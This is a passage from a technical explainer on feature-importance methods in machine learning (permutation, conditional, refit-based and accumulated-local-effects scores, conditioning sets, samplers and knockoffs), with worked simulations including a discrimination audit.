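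LOCO also needs stronger assumptions than CFI. A non-zero CFI implies that the feature and the target are dependent given the other features, even if the model is bad. Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero LOCO implies this only if both the original and the retrained model are optimal, under squared or cross-entropy loss. For example, the overfitted model that adds five times a column of noise to its prediction has an expected CFI of zero for that column. Retraining without the column removes the error and gives a strongly negative LOCO, which results from a fault in the first model and is not evidence of a link between the column and the target.

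Chance differences between two training runs can have a similar effect. Hooker and colleagues tested whether retraining could wrongly identify useless features as important. To the ten real features they added noise features, each with a correlation of 0.7 to one of the real ones, so they added no information once the real ones were known. A test at the 5% level should flag such features in about 5% of trials. Permute and relearn flagged them far more often in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. The rate stayed near 5% with condition and relearn, in which the replacement values keep their correlations with the other features. Hooker and colleagues consider this method "essentially the gold standard", and they expect dropping the features to fail in the same way as permuting them.

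Retraining can also measure a feature's importance without conditioning on all the others. Ewald and colleagues train a model on one feature alone and compare its loss with that of the best constant prediction. In the five-feature simulation, this correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ as associated with the target. The optimal reduction in squared error from $X_3$ alone is 1.00, although its PFI, CFI and LOCO are all zero. For any set $G$, they compare a model trained on $G$ with one trained on $G$ and the feature of interest. This tests dependence given $G$ without unseen inputs or the independence assumptions that relative importance needs, although both models again have to be optimal. Retraining therefore lets an analyst study the data without extrapolating or having to condition on everything, but it can't describe how an existing model responds.

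### Importance from accumulated local effects

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) proposes a score intended to avoid distant extrapolation while still describing the original model. The score uses many small changes to a feature instead of one large replacement. The paper also argues that conditional permutation substantially understates the importance of features that correlate with others, and that this problem is as serious as extrapolation.

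1. For a real row, change the feature of interest slightly, leave the other features as they are, and record how much the prediction changes. This is a local effect.
2. Add up the local effects along a path through the data, from low to high values of the feature. At each stage, the local effects come from rows that really have values near that point. The result is a curve that shows how the prediction changes with the feature.
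3. Repeat this for many paths, and take the variance over both the curves and the values of the feature as the score.

For the five houses, the method might compare the predictions for a six-room house at 150 and 160 square metres, but it would not put six rooms in 30 square metres. An older version, designed for plots, averages the local effects at each value before adding them up, so interactions can disappear. For the model $x_1x_2$ with two independent features centred on zero, raising $X_1$ increases the prediction in half of the rows and reduces it in the others, and the average effect is zero. The new score keeps the separate curves, so it reflects the interaction.

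When the feature enters the model additively, the score equals the variance of its term, $\mathrm{Var}(f_j(X_j))$. For a linear term with coefficient $b$ and a standardised feature, this is $b^2$ whatever the correlation, which is half the loss-optimal model's PFI. In the paper's experiments, the rankings agreed closely with PFI when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated badly, they were closer than PFI's to reasonable definitions of the true importance, and they varied less between small training samples. The method needs no retraining or estimate of the conditional distribution, and it can be orders of magnitude faster than common alternatives.

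How well the method handles correlated features depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose it divides the range from −2 to 2 of a standard normal feature into 100 steps, each 0.04 wide. If a second feature correlates with the first at 0.9, the first still varies with a standard deviation of 0.44 once the second is known, so a small step stays among realistic inputs. That should help with forests like the one in Hooker and colleagues' two-feature example, which was accurate near the data. But the near-copies in Ewald and colleagues' simulation differ by noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a single step is forty times as large and produces a combination that never occurs.

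For near-duplicates, the score depends on slopes that the data barely determine. The model $x_1$ would give two near-identical features scores of 1 and 0, while $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ would give each about 0.25, even though the predictions are almost the same. The linear regression's term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ would give each useless near-copy a score of about 0.13. The paper accepts this kind of result because it treats the model as given and a poor model as a separate problem. Since the score never uses the target, an overfitted noise term also counts in full.

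The charge that conditional scores understate importance is fair if importance means the effect of changing one input to the model. In Hooker and colleagues' table, a feature with a coefficient of 1 ranks below one with a coefficient of 0.5. But CFI and LOCO measure what a feature adds to the others, and a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. Borgonovo and colleagues stay closer to the criticism of extrapolation, and say that extrapolation affects every non-trivial approach to variable importance. Their remedies include restricted designs for accumulated-local-effects plots.

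### Weighting the training data

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, instead change how the model learns. They begin with a forest that predicts $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise from those two features and three others that have no effect. The two useful features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. Over 1,000 simulations with 1,000 rows each, the useless features received the highest importance. (Importance here is the total reduction in the target's variance from all splits on a feature, without any redrawing.) This happened because each useless feature has a covariance of $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ with the target, while each useful one has a covariance of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between the useful features to 0.8 as well, each useful feature's covariance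 with the target rose to 1.8, and the useful features ranked highest.

Their method gives some training rows more weight so that the feature under consideration is no longer related to the others. The exact weight of a row is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x_j)\,p(x_R)}{p(x_j, x_R)} = \frac{p(x_j)}{p(x_j \mid x_R)}.$$

Each row's weight is the redrawn distribution for the empty set divided by the observed distribution, both evaluated at that row, so a row with an unusual combination of values gets a large weight. The weighted data then approximate a free shuffle using only real rows. In the example, a useless feature would have no association with the target after weighting, while $X_1$ would keep its own effect.

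Fröhlich and colleagues compute separate weights for each candidate feature at every split in a random forest, then choose the split that most reduces the weighted variance. To train a neural network, they pick one feature at random for each small batch of rows, favouring features that currently matter most to the predictions. They then weight the rows in the batch so that this feature is unrelated to the others.

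A few rows can end up with most of the weight, which makes the estimates unstable. The effective sample size, usually defined as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how many equally weighted rows would carry as much information. Fröhlich and colleagues set a minimum effective sample size and spread the largest weights over the other rows until the sample reaches it. A higher minimum preserves more of the model's accuracy but removes less of the correlation between features. In their simulations, weighting consistently improved the importance scores. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary test data and often improved on data with a different distribution.

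The method assumes that the data contain enough rows in which the features disagree. For two normal features with correlation $\rho$ and exact weights, the effective share of a large sample is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}}{1 - \rho^2} \quad \text{for } \rho < 0.5.$$

This share is 88% at a correlation of 0.3 and 71% at 0.4. From 0.5 upwards, the variance of the weights is infinite, and the share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. At the correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 in these experiments, the method therefore relies heavily on the minimum, and the weighted features remain partly correlated.

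When two features are near-duplicates, the exact weights would fall mostly on the few rows that distinguish them. Imposing a minimum brings the weights closer to equal, so the forest divides the importance between the two features, much as an ordinary forest would. With exact duplicates, no weighting can reveal which one matters, because no row distinguishes them. The method also requires a good estimate of how the feature of interest depends on the others, and Fröhlich and colleagues assume regression with noise that is independent of the features. Like LOCO, it requires training a new model, so the scores describe the weighted forest or network, not one already in use.

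## Which variables belong in the set?

An analyst who has to score an existing model can't reweight its training data or retrain it, but can choose which relationships the redrawn values keep. Each variable added to the conditioning set preserves one more relationship, and the resulting change in the score is also informative.

### What a change in the score means

Theorem 2 of König and colleagues concerns an analyst who already has a set $G$ and adds further variables $N$. If the score changes, the feature of interest and the new variables are dependent given the old set:

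$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^{G} \neq \mathrm{RFI}_j^{G\cup N} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp X_N \mid X_G.$$

Suppose the set for floor area contains the number of rooms, and adding garden size lowers floor area's score. Floor area and garden size must then be related among houses with the same number of rooms.

If garden size adds nothing about floor area once the number of rooms is known, the redrawn data have the same distribution whether or not garden size is in the set. This holds for any model and any loss, and for variables the model never received.

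The converse of the theorem doesn't hold. An unchanged score doesn't prove independence, for the same reasons that a zero score doesn't. A changed score shows that the new variables are related to the feature of interest, but not which influences which or whether the new variables are related to the target.

### Steps from PFI to CFI

Suppose an analyst starts with the empty set and adds the remaining features one at a time, which gives the sets $G_0 = \emptyset, G_1, \dots, G_m = R$. The gap between PFI and CFI is then a sum of steps:

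$$\mathrm{PFI}_j - \mathrm{CFI}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{RFI}_j^{G_{k-1}} - \mathrm{RFI}_j^{G_k}\Big).$$

Theorem 2 applies to each step separately. The total is the same whatever the order, but the individual steps are not, and a simulation by König and colleagues shows by how much they can differ. They generated the data from these equations:

$$X_2 = X_1 + e_2,\quad X_3 = X_2 + e_3,\quad X_4 = X_1 + e_4,\quad Y = X_3 + X_4 + e_Y.$$

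$X_1$ and the noise terms are independent and normal. The standard deviation is 1 for $X_1$, $e_2$ and $e_4$, 0.3 for $e_3$, and 0.5 for $e_Y$. König and colleagues fitted a linear regression with all four features to 90,000 rows and computed the scores on another 10,000. The regression learned almost exactly $x_3 + x_4$, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ score zero under every conditioning set.

For $X_3$ and $X_4$, the exact score is twice the part of the feature's variance that the conditioning set leaves unexplained. For example, when $X_4$ is conditioned on $X_2$, half of the variance of $X_1$ remains unexplained, because $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise of equal variance. Adding the variance of $e_4$ gives 1.5, and doubling gives 3.0.

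| Conditioning set | Score of $X_3$ | Score of $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty (PFI) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| {$X_1$} | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| {$X_2$} | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| {$X_1$, $X_2$} | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| all remaining features (CFI) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the analyst adds $X_1$ to the conditioning set first, the score of $X_3$ falls by 2.0, and adding $X_2$ lowers it by another 2.0. If the analyst adds $X_2$ first, the score falls by 4.0, and adding $X_1$ doesn't change it. The amount of $X_3$'s importance that comes from its relationship with $X_1$ is therefore undefined until the analyst specifies which variables are already in the set.

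Averaging the steps over all orders, as Shapley values do, would give one number per variable: 0.83 for $X_1$, 2.83 for $X_2$ and 0.33 for $X_4$. But $X_4$ has no influence on $X_3$. It gets a share because $X_3$ and $X_4$ both depend on $X_1$, and in some orders $X_4$ enters before $X_1$ and $X_2$. Steps can also be negative when the model contains interactions, so PFI and CFI may be equal only because nonzero steps cancel.

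### A protected attribute and a legitimate explanation

König and colleagues designed this simulation with discrimination audits in mind. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as age or sex, that a decision should not depend on. If the model uses only other features that carry information about the attribute, the attribute scores zero, but the scores of those features change when it is added to the conditioning set.

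Suppose $X_1$ is a job applicant's age, $X_2$ their years of work experience, $X_3$ their skills test result and $X_4$ their years at the current address. Conditioning on age lowers the importance scores of the test result and the address by 2.0 each, about half of each feature's PFI. So both features bring information about age into the predictions.

An employer may reply that experience is a fair reason to prefer older applicants. König and colleagues call such a variable *resolving*, and they test the reply by putting experience into the set first and then adding age. The score of the test result stays at 0.2 when age is added, so experience resolves the influence of age on it. The score of the address falls from 3.0 to 2.0, so some influence of age remains.

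The last step quantifies only influence that the resolving variable does not account for, as König and colleagues write, but it can miss part of that influence. In the simulation, age affects the address directly and never through experience, so the whole 2.0 is unresolved. The step is only 1.0 because experience is also a rough measure of age, and adding it first already removes half of the effect. The more a supposedly legitimate variable resembles the protected attribute, the more unresolved influence the step can miss. If experience tracked age more closely, with a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the step would shrink to 0.02 and an auditor might clear the address.

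Summing the scores for single features also doesn't give the overall effect on the decision. If the target and the model used $x_3 - x_4$ instead of $x_3 + x_4$, every score in the table would stay the same, because the formula squares the coefficients. But the two influences of age would cancel, making the predictions independent of age. An auditor who wants to know whether older applicants receive different predictions should compare the predictions directly, and use the stepwise scores to identify the features responsible.

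Calling any of this "influence" requires causal knowledge too. The scores depend on the model and the joint distribution of the variables, and the same distribution could arise if $X_4$ influenced $X_1$. The direction is clear for age, since moving house doesn't change a person's age, but it may be unclear for an attribute such as income.

### A common cause that the model never saw

The other simulation is the one with the missing common cause, $C$:

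$$X_2 = C + e_2,\quad X_3 = C + e_3,\quad Y = X_1 + X_2 + C + e_Y.$$

Here $X_1$, $C$ and $e_2$ have a standard deviation of 1, and $e_3$ and $e_Y$ have a standard deviation of 0.5. $C$ is a confounder, meaning a variable that influences both a feature and the target. The regression was fitted on only $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and gave $1.0x_1 + 1.17x_2 + 0.67x_3$. $X_3$ has no effect on the target, but the regression uses it to estimate $C$. The best estimate of $C$ from $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $(X_2 + 4X_3)/6$, which explains the 0.67 on $X_3$ and the extra 0.17 on $X_2$.

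| Feature | Empty set (PFI) | All remaining features (CFI) | {$C$} |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $X_2$ | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| $X_3$ | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Conditioning on $C$ can't change the score of $X_1$, which is independent of $C$. The score of $X_3$ drops to zero because $C$ was its only link to the target. $X_2$ has its own effect on the target and keeps a score of 2.3. Conditioning on all the model's other features, as CFI does, doesn't separate $X_2$ from $X_3$ in this way, because those features measure the confounder $C$ only imperfectly.

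However, a vanishing score does not prove that the added variable is a confounder. The score of $X_3$ would also fall to nearly zero if $C$ were a second, very precise measurement of $X_3$.

### Why the published charts show other numbers

The bar charts in König and colleagues' conference slides agree in direction with these calculations for every comparison the paper makes, but many bars have different heights.

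| Simulation | Feature | Conditioning set | Exact score | Score on the slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | $X_3$ | {$X_1$} | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Audit | $X_4$ | {$X_1$} | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Audit | $X_4$ | {$X_2$} | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Audit | $X_4$ | {$X_1$, $X_2$} | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Audit | $X_4$ | all remaining | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Common cause | $X_2$ | {$C$} | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Common cause | $X_2$ | empty | 5.4 | 4.1 |
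| Common cause | $X_3$ | empty | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The sampler probably caused the gaps under non-empty sets. König and colleagues used model-X knockoffs, artificial copies of a group of variables. Swapping a variable with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged, but this requirement does not make a knockoff independent of its own original given the other variables. R Documentation's *Model-X Gaussian knockoffs*, a manual page for a widely used implementation, lists three methods for keeping the correlation between the two low, and some correlation can remain. A replacement that still resembles the original value keeps part of its association with the target, which violates the independence condition in the definition of relative importance.

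The simplest of the three methods has a closed formula, which R Documentation's *create.solve_equi* gives as $s = \min(2\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma), 1)$. Here $\Sigma$ is the group's covariance matrix, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when some variables nearly determine each other. The number $s$ is a variable's variance minus its covariance with its knockoff. For a feature with coefficient $b$ and a set within the model's features, the score becomes $2b^2s$ instead of the exact value. With the covariances of the two simulations, this method reproduces every bar for a non-empty set to within about 0.02, or to the one decimal shown in the audit chart.

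It also explains the strangest bar, the 0.2 for $X_4$ given all remaining features. All variables in a group share one $s$. Because $X_2$ nearly determines $X_3$, the shared $s$ is only about 0.09, which makes the knockoff of $X_4$ almost a copy of $X_4$, even though $X_4$ has plenty of variation of its own.

Knockoffs can't explain the two bars for the empty set, because a free shuffle doesn't need them. The bars would have these heights if each feature had received the shuffled values of the column before it, in a table with $C$ as the first column. $X_2$ would then receive values with the variance of $X_1$, which gives $1.17^2 \times (2 + 1) = 4.1$. $X_3$ would receive values with the variance of $X_2$, which gives $0.67^2 \times (1.25 + 2) = 1.5$. Both explanations come from matching numbers, and only the original simulation code could confirm them.

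The paper's conclusions still hold, but other conclusions drawn from the same charts would be wrong. $X_4$ is independent of $X_2$ given $X_1$, so adding $X_2$ to the conditioning set {$X_1$} should not change $X_4$'s score. On the slides the score falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and someone applying Theorem 2 to that drop would infer a dependence that does not exist. The software package that now accompanies the paper, fippy, includes samplers that draw directly from the normal conditional distribution, which would avoid the problem.

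### The roles a variable can play

In the table, a loss-optimal model uses a feature of interest $X$ and one other variable $Z$. Every noise term, and every variable that nothing else influences, has variance 1 unless the table gives a different value. The target may contain further noise, which doesn't affect the scores.

| Role of $Z$ | Example | Score of $X$, empty set | Score of $X$, set {$Z$} |
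|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of $X$ | $Z = X$ + noise of variance 0.01, $Y = X$ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Confounder | $X = Z$ + noise, $Y = X + Z$ | 4 | 2 |
| Mediator | $Z = X$ + noise, $Y = X + Z$ | 2 | 1 |
| Common effect of $X$ and $Y$ | $Z = X + Y$, with $X$ and $Y$ independent | 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated to $X$ | $Y = X + Z$, with $X$ and $Z$ independent | 2 | 2 |

The scores for the mediator and the common effect are identical, although $X$ influences the target in one case and is unrelated to it in the other. So an analyst can't determine a variable's role from the scores and needs to know how the data arose.

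Including a near-copy of a feature in the conditioning set removes almost all of that feature's importance score. With two thermometers, for example, the low score is appropriate for deciding whether the second is worth buying, but misleading for deciding whether temperature matters.

Conditioning on a confounder removes the part of the feature's variation that comes from the confounder. In the table, half of the variance of $X$ comes from $Z$, and conditioning on $Z$ halves the score. The remaining score measures the model's use of the variation that belongs to $X$ alone. Conditioning on a variable that isn't a confounder can also lower the score. In the audit simulation, $X_2$ affects the target only through $X_3$, yet conditioning on $X_2$ lowers the score of $X_3$ from 4.2 to 0.2. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 0.2 that $X_3$ has little effect on the target, when it is a direct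 cause.

A mediator $Z$ passes on some of the feature $X$'s effect to the target. Using the empty conditioning set leaves out this part of the effect, because redrawing $X$ doesn't change the recorded value of $Z$. In the table's example, raising $X$ by one unit in the real world raises the target by two, one unit directly and one through $Z$. The model $x + z$ has a coefficient of only 1 on $X$, which gives $X$ a PFI of 2. A model trained without $Z$ would learn $2x$, and $X$ would have a PFI of 8. To measure the total effect, the analyst has to keep the mediator out of both the model and the conditioning set.

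### Common effects

A common effect, or *collider*, is a variable that two other variables influence. Suppose a college adds an applicant's exam result $X$ and sporting ability $Y$ to get an admission score $Z$, and $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated among applicants. Among applicants with the same score, those with better exam results must be worse at sport, just as houses of the same price with more rooms tended to have less floor area. This association between exam results and sporting ability does not mean that either affects the other.

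Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, give colliders as a reason to condition on only some features. They cite the distinction in causal research between good controls, which remove a misleading association, and bad controls, which create one. For importance scores, though, leaving the collider out of the set may not be enough. A model trained to predict sporting ability from the exam result $X$ and the collider $Z$ will learn $z - x$, which predicts ability exactly and gives the exam result a PFI of 2. Adding $Z$ to the set lowers the score to 1. Training the model on $Z$ introduced the association, and only a set that determines $X$ makes the score zero. If the model were trained without $Z$, the best model would ignore the exam result, which would then score zero for every set.

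Conditioning on a collider can distort the scores even when the collider is outside the model. Suppose a model receives only the exam result $X$ and, through overfitting, predicts $-0.1x$. Under a free shuffle, the expected score of $X$ is zero because $X$ and $Y$ are independent. If an auditor then adds the admission score to the set, the redrawn exam results become correlated with sporting ability, $Y$. Their average product with $Y$ is 0.5 instead of 0, and the score becomes $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. An overfitted coefficient of $+0.1$ would have given $-0.1$. Adding variables from outside the training data helped in the simulation with $C$, but here it produces a nonzero score for a feature unrelated to the target.

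Colliders among the features also affect the order of the steps. Let $X$ and $W$ be independent, each with variance 1, let $Z = X + W$, and let the model have a coefficient of 1 on $X$.

| Conditioning set | Score of $X$ |
|---|---|
| empty | 2 |
| {$W$} | 2 |
| {$Z$} | 1 |
| {$Z$, $W$} | 0 |

Adding $W$ to the conditioning set first leaves the score unchanged, but adding it after $Z$ reduces the remaining score to zero. This is the reverse of the audit simulation, where $X_1$ affected the score of $X_3$ only if it was added before $X_2$. An analyst who tests each candidate by adding it alone to an empty set would discard $W$ too early.

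### What counts as irrelevant

By Theorem 2, adding a variable that is independent of the feature of interest, given the current set, does not change the exact score, however strongly that variable is related to the target. The only drawback is that the sampler has one more variable to handle. In the last row of the table of roles, $Z$ explains as much of the target as $X$ does, yet including it does not change the score of $X$. A variable with no effect on the target can still change the score a great deal if it is related to the feature, as near-copies do. How well each variable predicts the target is therefore the wrong criterion for selecting the conditioning set.

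### The same sets for a linear model and a random forest

Blesch and colleagues tested several conditioning sets on a modified version of the audit simulation. They kept the arrows among $X_1$ to $X_4$ and the target but gave $X_3$ the larger noise (standard deviation 1) and $X_4$ the smaller (0.3). They also added $X_5$, which depends on $X_3$ and doesn't affect the target. In each of 50 runs, they drew 3,000 rows and scored a linear regression and a random forest.

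The linear regression gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_5$ coefficients close to zero, and its PFI matched the exact values of 6.0 for $X_3$ and 2.2 for $X_4$. The forest also gave importance to these three features, which have no direct effect, because it used them as partial substitutes for $X_3$ and $X_4$. Blesch and colleagues say that the linear model "inherently conditions on all other features". This is true of its coefficients, each of which measures an effect with the other features held fixed, but not of its PFI, since the 6.0 for $X_3$ still includes all the variation that $X_3$ shares with $X_2$.

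Conditioning on $X_1$ lowered the score of $X_3$, and conditioning on $X_2$ lowered it more. Once $X_2$ was in the set, adding $X_1$ made almost no difference, the same pattern as with the test result, experience and age. Blesch and colleagues used such comparisons to check their sampler, which draws new values from a type of random forest. For the linear model, the score of $X_3$ given $X_2$ was about 2.2, with or without $X_1$, compared with an exact value of 2.0. The score of $X_4$ was about 0.4 given $X_1$ and stayed there given all the other features.

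Comparing scores between sets can reveal a bad sampler, as with the slides, but passing that last check doesn't show that the sampler is accurate. The estimated scores of $X_4$ are equal, as Theorem 2 requires, but they differ from the exact value of 0.18. The sampler apparently spreads the redrawn values too widely when two features are as close as $X_1$ and $X_4$, and it does so for every set that contains $X_1$.

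For the forest, conditioning can remove the importance that came from substitution, though not equally for all features. $X_5$ is related to everything else only through $X_3$, so by Lemma 1 its score must be zero when $X_3$ is in the set and the sampler is exact, even in a forest that relies on $X_5$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ remain related to each other given $X_3$ and $X_4$, so redrawing one of them given only $X_3$ and $X_4$ still produces unusual combinations, which may change a forest's predictions. If the set contains all the other features, the lemma applies to $X_1$ and $X_2$ as well.

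### Hour, temperature and season

Blesch and colleagues then analyzed hourly bicycle rentals, where the true importance scores are unknown but some relationships between the variables follow from the calendar. They trained random forests on two thirds of 8,645 rows, repeated this 50 times, and measured the importance of the hour of the day and the temperature under several conditioning sets.

The importance of both features rose when the conditioning set contained only an indicator for working days. Blesch and colleagues attribute this to interactions, since people commute at particular hours on working days. But an interaction alone can't change the score. Working days and days off have the same 24 hours, so the hour is practically independent of the indicator, and by Theorem 2 its exact score should hardly move. Blesch and colleagues also note that season, time and weather don't influence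 whether a day is a working day. A more likely cause is that PFI shuffles real values, while their conditional scores use values from a fitted sampler, so the scores can differ even if the conditioning variable is irrelevant. Running the sampler with an empty set would show how much of the rise comes from using the sampler.

Conditioning on temperature lowered the importance of the hour, and adding the season lowered it again. Every season has the same 24 hours, so the season alone gives no information about the time of day. It becomes informative once the temperature is known, because 15 degrees suggests afternoon in winter but night in summer. Temperature is a common effect of hour and season, and the season corresponds to $W$ in the small example.

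## How large a set can be conditioned on reliably?

The exact scores in the earlier examples depend on the sampler drawing from the true distribution of the feature of interest given the conditioning set. An analyst with real data has to estimate that distribution. The estimate usually gets worse as the set grows, because fewer rows are similar on every variable in it.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 rows and wants to redraw a value from the 30 most similar ones. If the conditioning features are independent and uniform, a box that holds 30 rows has to cover 3% of the range of a single conditioning feature. With two features it has to cover 17% of each range, with five 50%, and with ten 70%, where "similar" rows are hardly more alike than rows picked at random. Related features fill less of the available space, so the problem is often less severe in real data, but every sampler still has to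 make up for the missing rows with an assumption.

### A limit on every test

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that testing whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous variable $Z$ requires some assumption about their distribution. Suppose a test raises a false alarm in at most, say, 5% of samples for every continuous distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent. Their theorem states that such a test also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of samples.

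The reason is that a finite sample can't rule out very intricate relationships with $Z$. Suppose price and floor area are dependent given garden size. A sceptic could claim that the twentieth decimal of the garden size determines both. Price and floor area would then be independent given garden size, because knowing the exact garden size would be enough to know both. No two gardens in the data are exactly the same size, so nobody can check the claim by comparing houses with equal garden sizes.

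The theorem has two exceptions that matter for importance scores. If $Z$ takes only a few values, as the number of rooms does, the analyst can test for dependence separately within each value. If the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known, a valid and useful test exists, and this exception covers conditional importance (CFI) with an exact sampler. With an estimated sampler, a claim that a feature adds something to the others is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the sampler. The theorem applies even when the conditioning set contains a single continuous variable.

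### An incomplete sampler acts like a smaller set

In this example, two normally distributed features each have variance 1, and the model has a coefficient of 1 on the feature of interest. The analyst sorts 1,000 rows by the other feature, splits them into equal groups and shuffles the feature of interest within each group. The table shows the expected score.

| Groups | Rows per group | Score at correlation 0.9 | Score at correlation 0.99 |
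|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact CFI | | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With two groups, the shuffle conditions only on whether the other feature is high or low, although the analyst believes it conditions on the whole feature. Knowing only high or low gives less information about the feature of interest than knowing the full value, so by the shift formula the redrawn rows move further from the observed distribution. A correlation of 0.9 between the two columns drops to 0.57 after the shuffle, and the model has to extrapolate again.

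With ten groups, the score is 16% too high at a correlation of 0.9 and three times too high at 0.99, although both conditioning sets contain one variable and the sampler is the same. Reliability therefore depends on how large the sampler's error is compared with the variation that the set leaves in the feature of interest, and there is no fixed limit on the number of variables. Conditioning on a single near-copy of the feature can be less reliable than conditioning on a dozen weakly related features.

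### Normal distributions and subgroups

The simplest sampler treats the features as jointly normal. The distribution of $X_j$ given $X_G = x_G$ is then also normal, with

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean} &= \mu_j + \Sigma_{jG}\Sigma_{GG}^{-1}(x_G - \mu_G), \\
\text{variance} &= \Sigma_{jj} - \Sigma_{jG}\Sigma_{GG}^{-1}\Sigma_{Gj},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mu$ holds the means of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariances. The analyst estimates both once, and a new conditioning set only calls for different blocks of $\Sigma$. Burk and colleagues describe this sampler as fast but limited to continuous features.

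Large conditioning sets are a problem even if the features are normally distributed. With 300 rows and 99 conditioning features, the formula understates the conditional variance by a third on average, and the variance of the error in the estimated mean is half the true conditional variance. For a linear term in a loss-optimal model, the two errors nearly offset each other, and the score is only about 9% too high. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) say in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that Gaussian samplers perform poorly in practice because covariances are hard to estimate.

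Molnar and colleagues shuffle the feature of interest within subgroups, so they don't need a formula for the distribution. A decision tree predicts the feature from the conditioning set, and each leaf becomes a group. The method works for categories as well as numbers, and an analyst can read the groups off the tree. According to *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022), it assumes that the data are separable into subgroups. If houses fall into flats and villas, and area is unrelated to everything else within each type, the shuffle is exact. The smooth relationship in the table above never satisfies the assumption completely, however many groups the tree forms. Each new conditioning set also requires a new tree.

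### Adversarial random forests

Blesch and colleagues use a sampler that learns the joint distribution of all the features and derives each conditional distribution from it.

1. Shuffle every column separately, and train a random forest to tell the real rows from the shuffled ones. The forest's splits pick up the relationships among the features.
2. Draw artificial rows from the leaves of this forest, and train another forest to tell them from the real rows.
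3. Repeat the second step until the forest does no better than guessing. Within each leaf, the features should now be roughly independent of each other.
4. To redraw $X_j$ for a particular row, weight each leaf by its share of the real data and by how well the row's values of $X_G$ fit it. Pick a leaf at random according to these weights, and draw $X_j$ from the values typical of that leaf.

Only the last step uses the conditioning set, so one fit works for every set and every feature of interest, as long as it included all the variables involved. The sampler handles mixed data. In an example by Burk and colleagues, it redraws the body mass of penguins given all the other columns, including the name of the island. One penguin's mass changes from 3,750 to 4,298 grams, and another's from 4,200 to 3,850. Burk and colleagues note that this flexibility requires more computing time and memory than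 the Gaussian formulas.

### Shuffling the residuals

In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) predict the feature of interest from all the others with a random forest. They then shuffle the prediction errors between rows and add them back to the predictions. If the forest predicts 150 square metres for a house and the shuffled error is −8, its new value is 142. The new values vary but keep the feature's relationship with the other features, because that relationship is contained in the predictions.

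According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, this is valid when the feature equals a function of the others plus noise that is independent of them, and the regression converges to that function. The redrawn values then approach the right distribution as the data grow. Jointly normal features always meet the noise condition. A yes/no feature usually doesn't. For example, a row with a predicted value of 0.7 could receive an error of 0.6 from another row and end up at 1.3.

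The noise may also vary in size. Shah and Peters give an example, originally designed for a different kind of test, in which $X = Z \cdot N$, with $Z$ and $N$ independent and standard normal. $X$ averages zero for every value of $Z$, but its spread is proportional to $|Z|$. A perfect regression of $X$ on $Z$ therefore predicts zero everywhere, and the errors equal the original values. Shuffling them is the same as the free shuffle, so the analyst who conditions on $Z$ this way gets permutation importance (PFI). A row with $Z = 0.1$ can receive $X = 2$, which is twenty standard deviations from the mean at that value of $Z$. The Gaussian formulas fail in the same way, because the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is zero. An adversarial forest could detect the problem, since large values of $X$ next to small values of $Z$ distinguish shuffled rows from real ones.

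Each feature of interest requires its own regression, and so does each new conditioning set. According to Chamma and colleagues, the total computation for a full analysis is proportional to the number of rows and to the square of the number of features. They still find that it takes far less computation than refitting importance (LOCO) with a neural network, because a small forest is enough to predict one feature from the others.

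### Why knockoffs are a different object

Knockoffs probably distorted the charts by König and colleagues. Swapping a knockoff with the variable it replaces must leave the joint distribution unchanged, but a knockoff can meet this condition and still resemble that variable. Relative importance requires the replacement to be independent of the target given the conditioning set alone, whereas a knockoff is independent of the target given all the original variables, including the one it replaces.

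For normal variables the gap has a simple form. Let $s$ again be the variance of $X_j$ minus its covariance with its knockoff. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, \tilde X_j \mid X_G) = \mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_G) - s.$$

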